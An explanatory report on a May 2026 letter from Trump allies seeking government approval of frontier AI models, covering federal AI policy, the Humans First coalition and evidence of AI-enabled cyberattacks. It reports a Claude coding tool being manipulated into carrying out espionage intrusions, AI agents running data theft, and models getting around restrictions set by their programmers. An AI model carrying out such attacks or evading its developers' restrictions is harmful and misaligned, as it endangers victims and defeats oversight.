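# The May 2026 letter from Trump allies asking for government approval of frontier AI models

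## The letter and the federal AI policy it challenged

On Friday 15 May 2026, more than 60 conservative allies of President Donald Trump sent him a letter asking for an executive order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The order would stop developers from releasing potentially dangerous frontier models until the government had tested and approved them. Humans First, which describes itself as a conservative social movement, organised the letter. The best-known signer was Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Trump did not grant the request. On 2 June he signed an order setting up a voluntary review for developers, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, still counts as a turn towards caution.

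The public learned of the letter on Monday 18 May from Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (MAGA, for "Make America Great Again", is the usual name for Trump's movement). Some headlines described the signers as organisations, including The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, but the signers named in that article are people, many listed with an organisation. *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*, from the radio station WCBM, counts Bannon "and 60 others", about three dozen of them church leaders, while Axios and Fortune (2026) both report more than 60 signers. These are all counts of individuals, so it is wrong to say that 60 groups signed the letter.

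The signers wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before deployment. Press accounts that mention "audits" are paraphrasing, since the word does not appear in the passages printed in *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) by the Washington Examiner, which had obtained the letter. The signers cited the strict control of nuclear materials and the certification of aircraft systems as precedents. They came closest to explaining why testing alone would not be enough when they wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves".

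### Testing a model and approving it

The part of the demand that met resistance was approval, which would give the government power over a model's release, beyond examining it through testing, evaluation and vetting. Axios reported that even the officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval.

In pre-release testing, a developer lets outside examiners use a model before the public can. The examiners look for weak safeguards and for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or giving real help with a biological weapon, and they report what they find. The developer then decides whether to fix any problems, wait, or release the model as it is, and the examiners cannot stop the release. Under an approval rule, also called licensing or preclearance, the examination could be the same, but the developer may not release the model until an official body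 approves it.

A delay in testing has little effect on the developer, which can release its model without the report, but a delay in approval keeps the model off the market. An approver also has to decide what is acceptable and defend that decision to the companies it rejects, whereas a tester only has to describe what a model can do. Finally, the approver needs legal authority to act against a company that releases a model without approval. An executive order can provide that authority only where the Constitution or Congress has already given the president the power.

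President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Biden used it to make companies training the largest models share certain safety results with the government, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). Those companies had to report, but they did not need permission. The signers of the May letter were therefore asking for two things that federal practice lacked, mandatory testing and a government veto, and the veto went beyond anything Biden had ordered.

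Government approval might not prove that a model is safe. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on 6 May that models should be released once "proven safe", and compared them to medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration must approve before sale. Rob van der Veer, founder of a collaborative project on AI security, supports testing but told Goldman that models "will remain fragile, no matter how much we test them". He advised designing the surrounding system as if the model could still fail. If he is right, an approver could at best judge the remaining risk acceptable, which is a weaker assurance than the proof of safety Hassett described.

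### Trump's AI policy up to March 2026

By the time of the letter, Trump had spent sixteen months removing AI rules. He revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by the legal database CounselStack. *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed three days later, dealt with what remained, though it often gets the credit for ending Biden's AI rules. In it Trump told three senior advisers to review every regulation, directive and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The text is narrower than Klare's description of it as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures, and at least one of Biden's creations, the government's AI testing institute, survived under another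 name.

Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days. *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, treated AI as a contest, chiefly with China, that American firms would win if the government stayed out of their way. Mathias Risse of Harvard's Kennedy School lists three pillars of the plan, the first of which is removing regulation that slows AI development. Most of that regulation was federal, but the plan also addressed state regulation. A moratorium on state AI laws had been dropped from Trump's tax bill earlier that summer, before the bill passed.

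By December 2025 federal AI policy was aimed mainly at the states. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, whose declared aim was a "minimally burdensome" national policy. According to the law firm Baker Botts, officials would identify onerous state AI laws, challenge them in court, restrict funding to states that kept them, and take steps towards having federal law override them (preemption). Another firm, Moore & Van Allen, notes exceptions, including child safety and the states' own purchase and use of AI. The news outlet SAN, in *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*, described the order as prohibiting states from regulating AI and then remarked that it "didn't exactly do anything". The description overstates the order's power, since a president cannot strike down a state law by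 executive order, but the remark understates its effect, because the threat of a lawsuit or a loss of funds can influence a legislature without any court ruling.

Lasting preemption needed Congress, so the December order required a proposal for legislation. The White House produced it in March 2026 as the National AI Legislative Framework, which the consultancy EY links to that order. The administration wanted one national law to replace what it called a patchwork of conflicting state laws. Allied organisations commended Trump for the framework in a letter to Congress dated 24 March, which Independent Women (2026) published. They called the framework optimistic and practical, and urged members to act on the barriers that remained. That letter came from groups, unlike the one Humans First sent seven weeks later.

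Conservative critics could therefore object both that the administration was trying to clear away state rules and that it had put no federal approval requirement in their place. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, considered the policy less coherent than either side did. He told WCBM that national AI policy had been "a bit wishy-washy", with shifting decisions on China, export controls and the regulation of large AI companies.

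### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to offer to the general public because of the model's skill with code. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls, let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a video component used in countless other programs. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without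 catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found several flaws and combined them on its own, so that someone with an ordinary user's access could take complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three projects have since patched these flaws.

A model that can find software flaws for repair can also find them for attack, and Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long. It set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It gave access to the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work. Anthropic planned to release models this capable more widely only once it had safeguards that could detect and block the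 most dangerous outputs, and to try those safeguards first on a less risky model. Some outsiders were suspicious of a company advertising its product as too dangerous to sell, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Mythos Preview is easy to confuse with Mythos 5, a separate model that Anthropic released in June. Neither Mythos 5 nor the related Fable 5 was out when the Humans First signers wrote to Trump. Anthropic later suspended both models for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

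Mythos Preview was awkward for the administration because its 2025 policy rested on a judgement that regulation was the bigger danger, since it would slow American firms down and let China win. The model presented a specific harm to weigh against that danger, of a kind that Trump's own officials had already told their testers to look for. Anthropic alone had decided to hold the model back. No federal rule required approval before release, so none would have stopped a less careful competitor from selling an equivalent model.

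The government was also in an open dispute with Anthropic. During contract negotiations in February, the company had insisted that the Defense Department not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which, according to Klare, essentially barred it from federal contracts. Two months later, the security of much American software depended on Anthropic's discretion.

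Klare attributes the change of mood to Mythos, the quarrel over who sets the rules for military AI, and evidence of advanced models getting around restrictions their programmers had imposed. He adds that experts soon saw that other companies, some of them Chinese, had capabilities similar to those of Mythos or would have them shortly. Supporters of approval can argue from this that one company's restraint delays the spread of such capabilities by only a few months, while opponents can argue that an American approval rule would not bind a Chinese developer. By early May, the White House was discussing whether to examine frontier models before release, and Goldman was describing an administration close to adopting policies it had attacked under Biden.

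### CAISI and its testing agreements

The government already had a body that could do the examining. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion on 3 June 2025, and in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Much of the work carried over all the same. Lutnick's department told CAISI to reach voluntary agreements with AI developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. (Later in 2026 it became the Center for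 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) raised doubts about its independence.)

The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, ten days before the letter, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* presents the new agreements as a reaction to Mythos Preview. The timing makes that plausible, though NIST did not mention the model when it announced the agreements.

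The agreements provide for real testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that examiners can see what the underlying model can do. Evaluators from across the government may take part, in classified settings if necessary. The testing leads to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so a company that disliked CAISI's findings could release the model anyway.

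The centre was also small. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, a tenth of what Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing in usage credits. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged it underfunded compared with its counterparts abroad. Chris Fall had been director only since the end of April, and his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, had held the job for only days. Much of the centre's work depends on the cooperation of the companies it examines, so Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit on machine-learning security, told Goldman he feared that the companies would end up policing themselves.

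An approval system would have required much more of such a body, and even people who favoured one hesitated to give CAISI full responsibility for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sent the White House its own advice that month. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed giving CAISI at least a technical advisory role, because of its evaluation record and existing agreements, until Congress could create a dedicated agency with the right staff and resources.

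## Humans First and the people who signed

Humans First was about four months old when it wrote to Trump, and it had called itself conservative for only a few weeks. Two employees of an AI-safety research centre had set it up as a nonpartisan group. The best-known signers had much longer records, some in conservative politics and some in campaigns about AI. Opponents paid more attention to the group's origins than to those records, and argued that the signers were fronting for somebody else.

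### How Humans First was built

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger, became a technology writer and then an editor on *War Room*, Bannon's podcast. He worries most about transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond the limits of human life. He thinks it is common among Silicon Valley's leaders and should especially trouble Christians because it sets human invention above God's creation. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First", according to *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Transformer discloses there that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose money is central to the dispute over Humans First.

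In 2025 Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the executive director and managing director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does technical and policy research and has a lobbying arm. Unlike many people in AI safety, Allen was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin. But he found their warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if exaggerated, and he agreed with them that conservatives would change their minds if someone explained the issue. He says the three men began talking that summer about creating Humans First.

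In January 2026 Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a special projects associate at CAIS, incorporated the California group that became Humans First. NBC News, quoted by Transformer, reported that CAIS "incubated" the group and gave it an initial loan, to be repaid once it had raised donations. Two months later Zhang and Agarwal incorporated a companion lobbying organisation, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article by the publication's owner, Jordan Schachtel.

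The founders wanted a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. CAIS staff asked people in AI safety who might lead the conservatives. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer, whom he knew as a fellow veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Kremer had already met Allen in December. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, took charge of the left wing.

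Humans First launched publicly in March and held at least nine town halls that month, including four in Florida in the first week. Kremer led supporters to the office of the speaker of the Florida House to demand a vote on an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis. The bill would stop children from having companion-chatbot accounts without a parent's permission. Spitfire News attended the New York meeting, which drew more than fifty people to a church auditorium. The audience seemed to lean liberal, and all three organisers who spoke had backgrounds on the left. Allen sat in a back corner. The organisers promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from "Big AI", a list of eleven companies that included Anthropic and OpenAI. Asked about funding, an organiser said that CAIS had incubated the group but that it had since become independent.

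A month after that meeting the partnership was over. Humans First announced in April that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" working for an "America First AI policy", and Kremer became its chair. The group used the same slogan for its platform, which *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reported in October. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original plan had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right spoke and worked too differently for it to succeed. She stressed to Transformer that a leader would lose trust by keeping official ties to the other side. Transformer suspects that attacks from other conservatives on the group's backers also played a significant role. These explanations are compatible, because anyone hoping to persuade Trump had good reason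 to end a formal partnership with Democrats, whether the complaints came from followers or critics.

McCoy helped turn the left wing into a separate organisation before departing, but the separation was still unfinished by the summer, well after it was announced. Transformer suggested that the new structure might work much like the old one. But the conservative group hired people with strong Trump credentials, including Sarah Makin, a senior adviser in his first administration; Chris Barron, who had spoken for his 2016 campaign in the media; and Cathy Latham, who had signed alternate ballots certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020. Allen, who had wanted a movement without a party, left over the split.

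Critics have sometimes gotten this history wrong. In *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien treats the group's nonpartisan label as a retreat from its America First position, although the group called itself nonpartisan before it took that position. The Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* names Kremer as the founder and omits Allen and CAIS.

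### The signers

Bannon brought his *War Room* audience, which he had been warning for more than a year that AI could destroy jobs on a large scale. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* quotes him calling AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind". He told Axios that the letter took things to the "next level".

Kremer organised some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and later chaired the Tea Party Express, a group that ran national bus tours. During Trump's first campaign and presidency she created several organisations to support him, including Women for Trump and Women for America First. Women for America First joined the effort to overturn his 2020 defeat, and its bus tour led to the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer helped obtain the rally's permit and spoke there, but she did not take part in the attack on the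 Capitol that followed.

She was also among the first to promote the false theory that President Obama was not born in the United States, and she was a leading denier of the 2020 election result. Barron, now the group's spokesman, objects to the phrase "conspiracy theories" for what he calls questions about voting irregularities and the origins of COVID. Steinhauser was drawn to her because she could inspire people to act and get a message across in the media. Her record also made her loyalty to Trump hard to question, which mattered a good deal in a letter asking him to change course.

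Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she became involved after reading about chatbots that manipulated children, or helped adults commit crimes or take their own lives. Bioweapons and computer attacks had little to do with her involvement. An approval rule for the most powerful new models would only partly address the harms she described, since many of them come from ordinary products already on the market. The letter combined her concerns with a remedy that AI-safety organisations had developed mainly to prevent larger disasters.

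Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek came from those organisations. Van Beek works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 that, as The Decoder notes, has pressed for AI regulation for years. Early in 2026, FLI launched an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million. Steinhauser is a Tea Party organiser who now works on AI full time, and he continued to cooperate with groups well outside Trump's coalition. In July he signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), alongside representatives of FLI and the progressive consumer group Public Citizen. Readers of press reports that call the signers Trump allies could easily miss that some of them already worked on AI regulation professionally.

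Michael Toscano, who represented family policy among the signatories, directs the Family First Technology Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation. Ten weeks before the letter, he had accused Silicon Valley and the federal government, then led by Trump, of a joint "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The letter was far more tactful, and presented mandatory approval as an example of the "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" that Trump had already shown.

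Ryan Girdusky is associated with the 1776 Project PAC, a political action committee known for backing conservative candidates in school board elections. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, was the academic among the prominent signatories. Neither man leads a mass organisation, but Girdusky's involvement suggested that Republican candidates might one day have to defend their position on AI, and Miller had already presented the argument about AI risk to a conservative audience.

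Church leaders were the largest and least famous group, making up more than half of the signers. The rest included regional activists. The pastors' signatures were valuable because of their congregations, not because pastors have special knowledge of frontier models. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University told WCBM that a coalition able to talk to church groups, fund candidates and work within states had many starting points for influencing national policy. He left open whether the letter alone would change anything.

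### Earlier alliances on AI

The letter followed a year in which religious conservatives, populists and AI-safety groups had repeatedly ended up on the same side. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote Trump an open letter about AI. They welcomed tools that would cure diseases and solve practical problems, but objected to autonomous machines that would surpass human intelligence and escape human control. That September, Miller told the audience at the National Conservatism conference, an annual meeting of the nationalist right in Washington, that the AI industry shared almost none of their values.

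In October 2025 FLI organised the next joint effort, which reached beyond conservatives. It was a public call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The signers included Bannon, Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

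Allen met this network while planning Humans First. Schachtel, citing The Verge, writes that the FLI leader Max Tegmark invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan and then, in January 2026, to a gathering of about 90 political and civic leaders at a New Orleans hotel. That conference led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI published on 4 March, the month Humans First launched. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's announcement, lists Bannon, Moore and the broadcaster Glenn Beck among the endorsers, along with Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Toscano's institute, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America also supported the declaration. Since then, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed it.

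Several of the declaration's 33 principles anticipate the letter. One calls for independent overseers with real authority to prohibit highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. Their review would take place before a company developed the system. Another principle would require testing chatbots before release for harms such as an increase in suicidal thoughts. The Humans First letter combined these ideas by proposing a power to prohibit the release of models that might help with bioweapons or attacks on infrastructure. Its request was smaller than the declaration's, which also included a ban on superintelligence for now and criminal penalties for some executives.

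The letter also had a much narrower set of supporters. Trump was unlikely to welcome advice from Rice, and a conservative organisation could approach him without her. This was the practical benefit of the April reorganisation, but it also made criticism easier, because the people no longer in public view were easy to find.

### The astroturfing charge

Schachtel accused Humans First of astroturfing, which means passing off a campaign funded or run by insiders as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. He said effective altruists had built the group to sell AI regulation to conservatives who would never accept it from them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and its donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Many accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits, regard effective altruism as inherently left-wing.

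The way the group was founded supports part of the charge. Professionals at CAIS incorporated it, lent it money and helped find its leaders before it had a public following. Transformer reports that CAIS had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, between November 2022 and early 2024. Schachtel puts the total above $12 million. The foundation's main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic. The documented funding route from the foundation to Humans First is indirect, through CAIS's loan. Neither Transformer nor Schachtel reports a direct grant, though the Washington Examiner's remark that early funding came from Open Philanthropy could suggest one.

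Schachtel adds that the group's website did not mention its founders' jobs at CAIS, and that before the reorganisation its Instagram account showed almost nobody but staff from effective altruist organisations. If he is right, the group was slow to disclose its origins, but it did not deny them, since an organiser told Spitfire News about CAIS in March. Schachtel presents Allen as a recruit who made the operation look respectable to the right, but Allen says he had the name and the idea of a movement by the spring of 2025 and took part in the planning from the beginning. CAIS did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

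Schachtel's most sweeping claim is that the purpose is censorship. The letter asked the government to examine models for their ability to help with weapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate markets, none of which requires rules about opinions. He could point to the signers' concern with election integrity and targeted disinformation, because an official with broad discretion to reject a model might stretch those categories to cover political speech. That is a serious objection to a loosely written approval law, but it is not evidence of what the group's founders intended.

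Other critics offer weaker evidence. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, found that Humans First used Action Network, an online organising platform that serves progressive causes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the finding "concerning". It is less surprising given that the group had started with a progressive wing a few months earlier. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, calculated that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years on left-of-centre politics, grants and lobbying, and accused them of hiring Republicans as cover. That figure covers the whole movement's spending and does not show how much reached Humans First. In a Fox News report, *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, Schmad (2026) objected that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists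 for its July protests against data centres. Those protests came two months after the letter and involved different people.

Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given CAIS nothing for several years, that Humans First was already independent when she joined, and that it had taken no money from him. "I don't know who he is," she told the Washington Examiner. Transformer's figures stop in early 2024, so they neither confirm nor contradict her claim about his donations, though "several years" would overstate a gap of little more than two. Her claim of independence needs more qualification, because she admitted to Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the CAIS loan and said it would raise more money over the following months to repay it. Humans First may be legally separate from CAIS and still have depended on it to get started.

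The accusers have interests of their own. Schachtel is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group on the accelerationist side. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to the French officer who led the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes most AI regulation. It began with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) in Transformer. These ties do not make the accusation false, but they show that well-funded professionals were working on both sides.

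Because of its donors, Humans First looked like an enemy of the AI industry to some conservatives but like its instrument to some people on the left. Spitfire News cited earlier Politico reporting in which critics called CAIS and similar organisations a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies, which might benefit if fear of extinction shaped the rules. CAIS disputed this. The theory is also hard to reconcile with Humans First's pledge not to take money from Anthropic and OpenAI.

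The charge fits the signers less well than the organisation. Bannon, Toscano, Miller and Steinhauser all held their views before Humans First launched. Schachtel concedes that Bannon's and Beck's scepticism may be genuine, and says the organisers "harvested" those views rather than created them. The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING* picks up this concession and asks which side is using the other. At a New Jersey demonstration in July, a reporter for The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* met a Trump supporter who recognised neither Humans First nor effective altruism and thought the word "astroturf" absurd. Her anger was her own, but she had come to oppose a data centre in her area, so her presence is poor evidence of popular demand for licensing frontier models.

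Kremer declined to tell Transformer how large the CAIS loan was, and the group did not answer when asked whether it had other funders. A small loan to cover the first few months would do little to undermine Kremer's claim of independence, while a large one, or further money from the same circle of donors, would support Schachtel's description of the group as a conservative front for someone else's programme. The available facts also don't establish who drafted the letter or whether anyone at CAIS saw it before the signers did.

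The accusation did damage even without those answers, because Trump distrusts political groups that are friendly with Democrats and he listened to Andreessen and other critics. In August, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quoted an unnamed source familiar with the administration as saying that nobody in Humans First had any access to or influence in the White House. Barron maintained that Trump would eventually understand what his base wanted. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by September the administration was itself attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration called this a distraction from growing public concern about what AI might do.

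## The dangers the letter names and the evidence for them

The Humans First letter gives three reasons why the government should approve the most powerful AI models before release: frontier models can already cause grave harm or soon will, the public cannot trust the companies that build them to police themselves, and the government already controls other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear materials and aircraft. The argument depends mostly on the first two reasons, because harmless models would need no approval, and a government veto would add little if developers reliably held back dangerous models.

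According to Gizmodo, the signers saw serious risks to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, election integrity, biosecurity and the military if companies deployed models "recklessly or without proper safeguards". The Washington Examiner printed a firmer passage, which says the most powerful systems "can now, or soon will be able to" help design bioweapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate markets. A claim about what models will soon do is hard to refute, but the signers also made one about the present. The Decoder reports that they said people already use AI for sophisticated cyberattacks, targeted disinformation and automated fraud. Of these uses, cyberattacks have the strongest evidence.

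### Cyberattacks and critical infrastructure

An attacker breaking into a network has to find a weakness, write code to exploit it, and then move through the network to something worth stealing or damaging. Each stage used to require specialist skill and many hours. A model that can do this work lets one person attempt what previously took a team.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete an exercise that hard before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over fully requires 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview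 took over the network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation centred on industrial equipment.

A newer version of the same model soon completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI tracks progress by estimating how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold per year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold growth per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but the margin is uncertain because AISI had just six tasks of eight hours or longer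 and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access, but drew no conclusion about whether it could beat good defences.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, assessed writing exploits and finding flaws separately. On exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded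 in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also jumped. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI scanners, so earlier models may have found most of the flaws. Epoch AI still rejected the charge of hype and expected that wide access to such a model would force everyone to patch software much faster.

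Criminals and spies were using AI in cyberattacks before Mythos. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the group had manipulated a Claude coding tool into attempting to infiltrate about 30 targets. The tool carried out attacks itself as well as giving advice. A year later Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described many kinds of attacker working in the same way. A suspected Russian espionage group automated much of its work, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority. Suspected affiliates of a criminal collective, ShinyHunters, broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data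 belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic has an interest in looking vigilant, but it has little reason to invent crimes committed with its own product. These cases are the best support for the signers' claim about the present.

Damage to physical infrastructure is harder to attribute to AI. Water plants and factories rely on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and machines. In August, five federal agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against American controllers. The agencies wrote, "This is not a theoretical risk", but they were describing reconnaissance and preparation, and reported no resulting damage. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated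 tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) says that two weeks before the warning, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (CBINEWS, 2026), an article in a Chinese trade publication, found no evidence, as of 17 August, that those hackers had used AI. Most of the victims were small systems whose controllers were exposed to the internet with default or weak passwords.

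The consequences were also modest. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) describes changes in water pressure and precautionary advice to boil water in some towns, and a reported four-day shutdown of a British power plant that did not affect the wider supply. Hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets in October. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security firm Recorded Future believes an Iranian group building AI into its operations, or an affiliate, was probably responsible, but could not determine whether AI played any part. Another security firm, Claroty, showed how AI might have helped by using about $6 worth of it to reproduce six months of manual research on the same brand of equipment in 28 minutes. But Claroty's Sean Tufts thought geopolitics was driving more of the increase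 in attacks than AI was.

An approval rule would have to identify the dangerous models, which may be difficult. Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, asked ten models to plan attacks on such systems and recorded 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded 18% to 32% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, reached 36%. These results suggest that a reputation for being at the frontier is a poor guide to this danger, though outsiders cannot check them because Frenos did not name the models.

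Open-weight models also limit how long an approval rule could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that the leading ones performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI shortly before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

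On cyberattacks, the AI industry largely accepts the signers' first premise. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely victims. It called for a surge in defence rather than the government approval of models that the signers wanted.

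### Biological weapons

A chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon by explaining methods, correcting mistakes and suggesting what to try when an experiment fails. Specialised models that design proteins could also help. But making a weapon also requires materials and considerable physical skill, and a person can follow correct advice badly. Experiments that compare novices with and without AI are therefore better evidence of this danger than a model's exam results.

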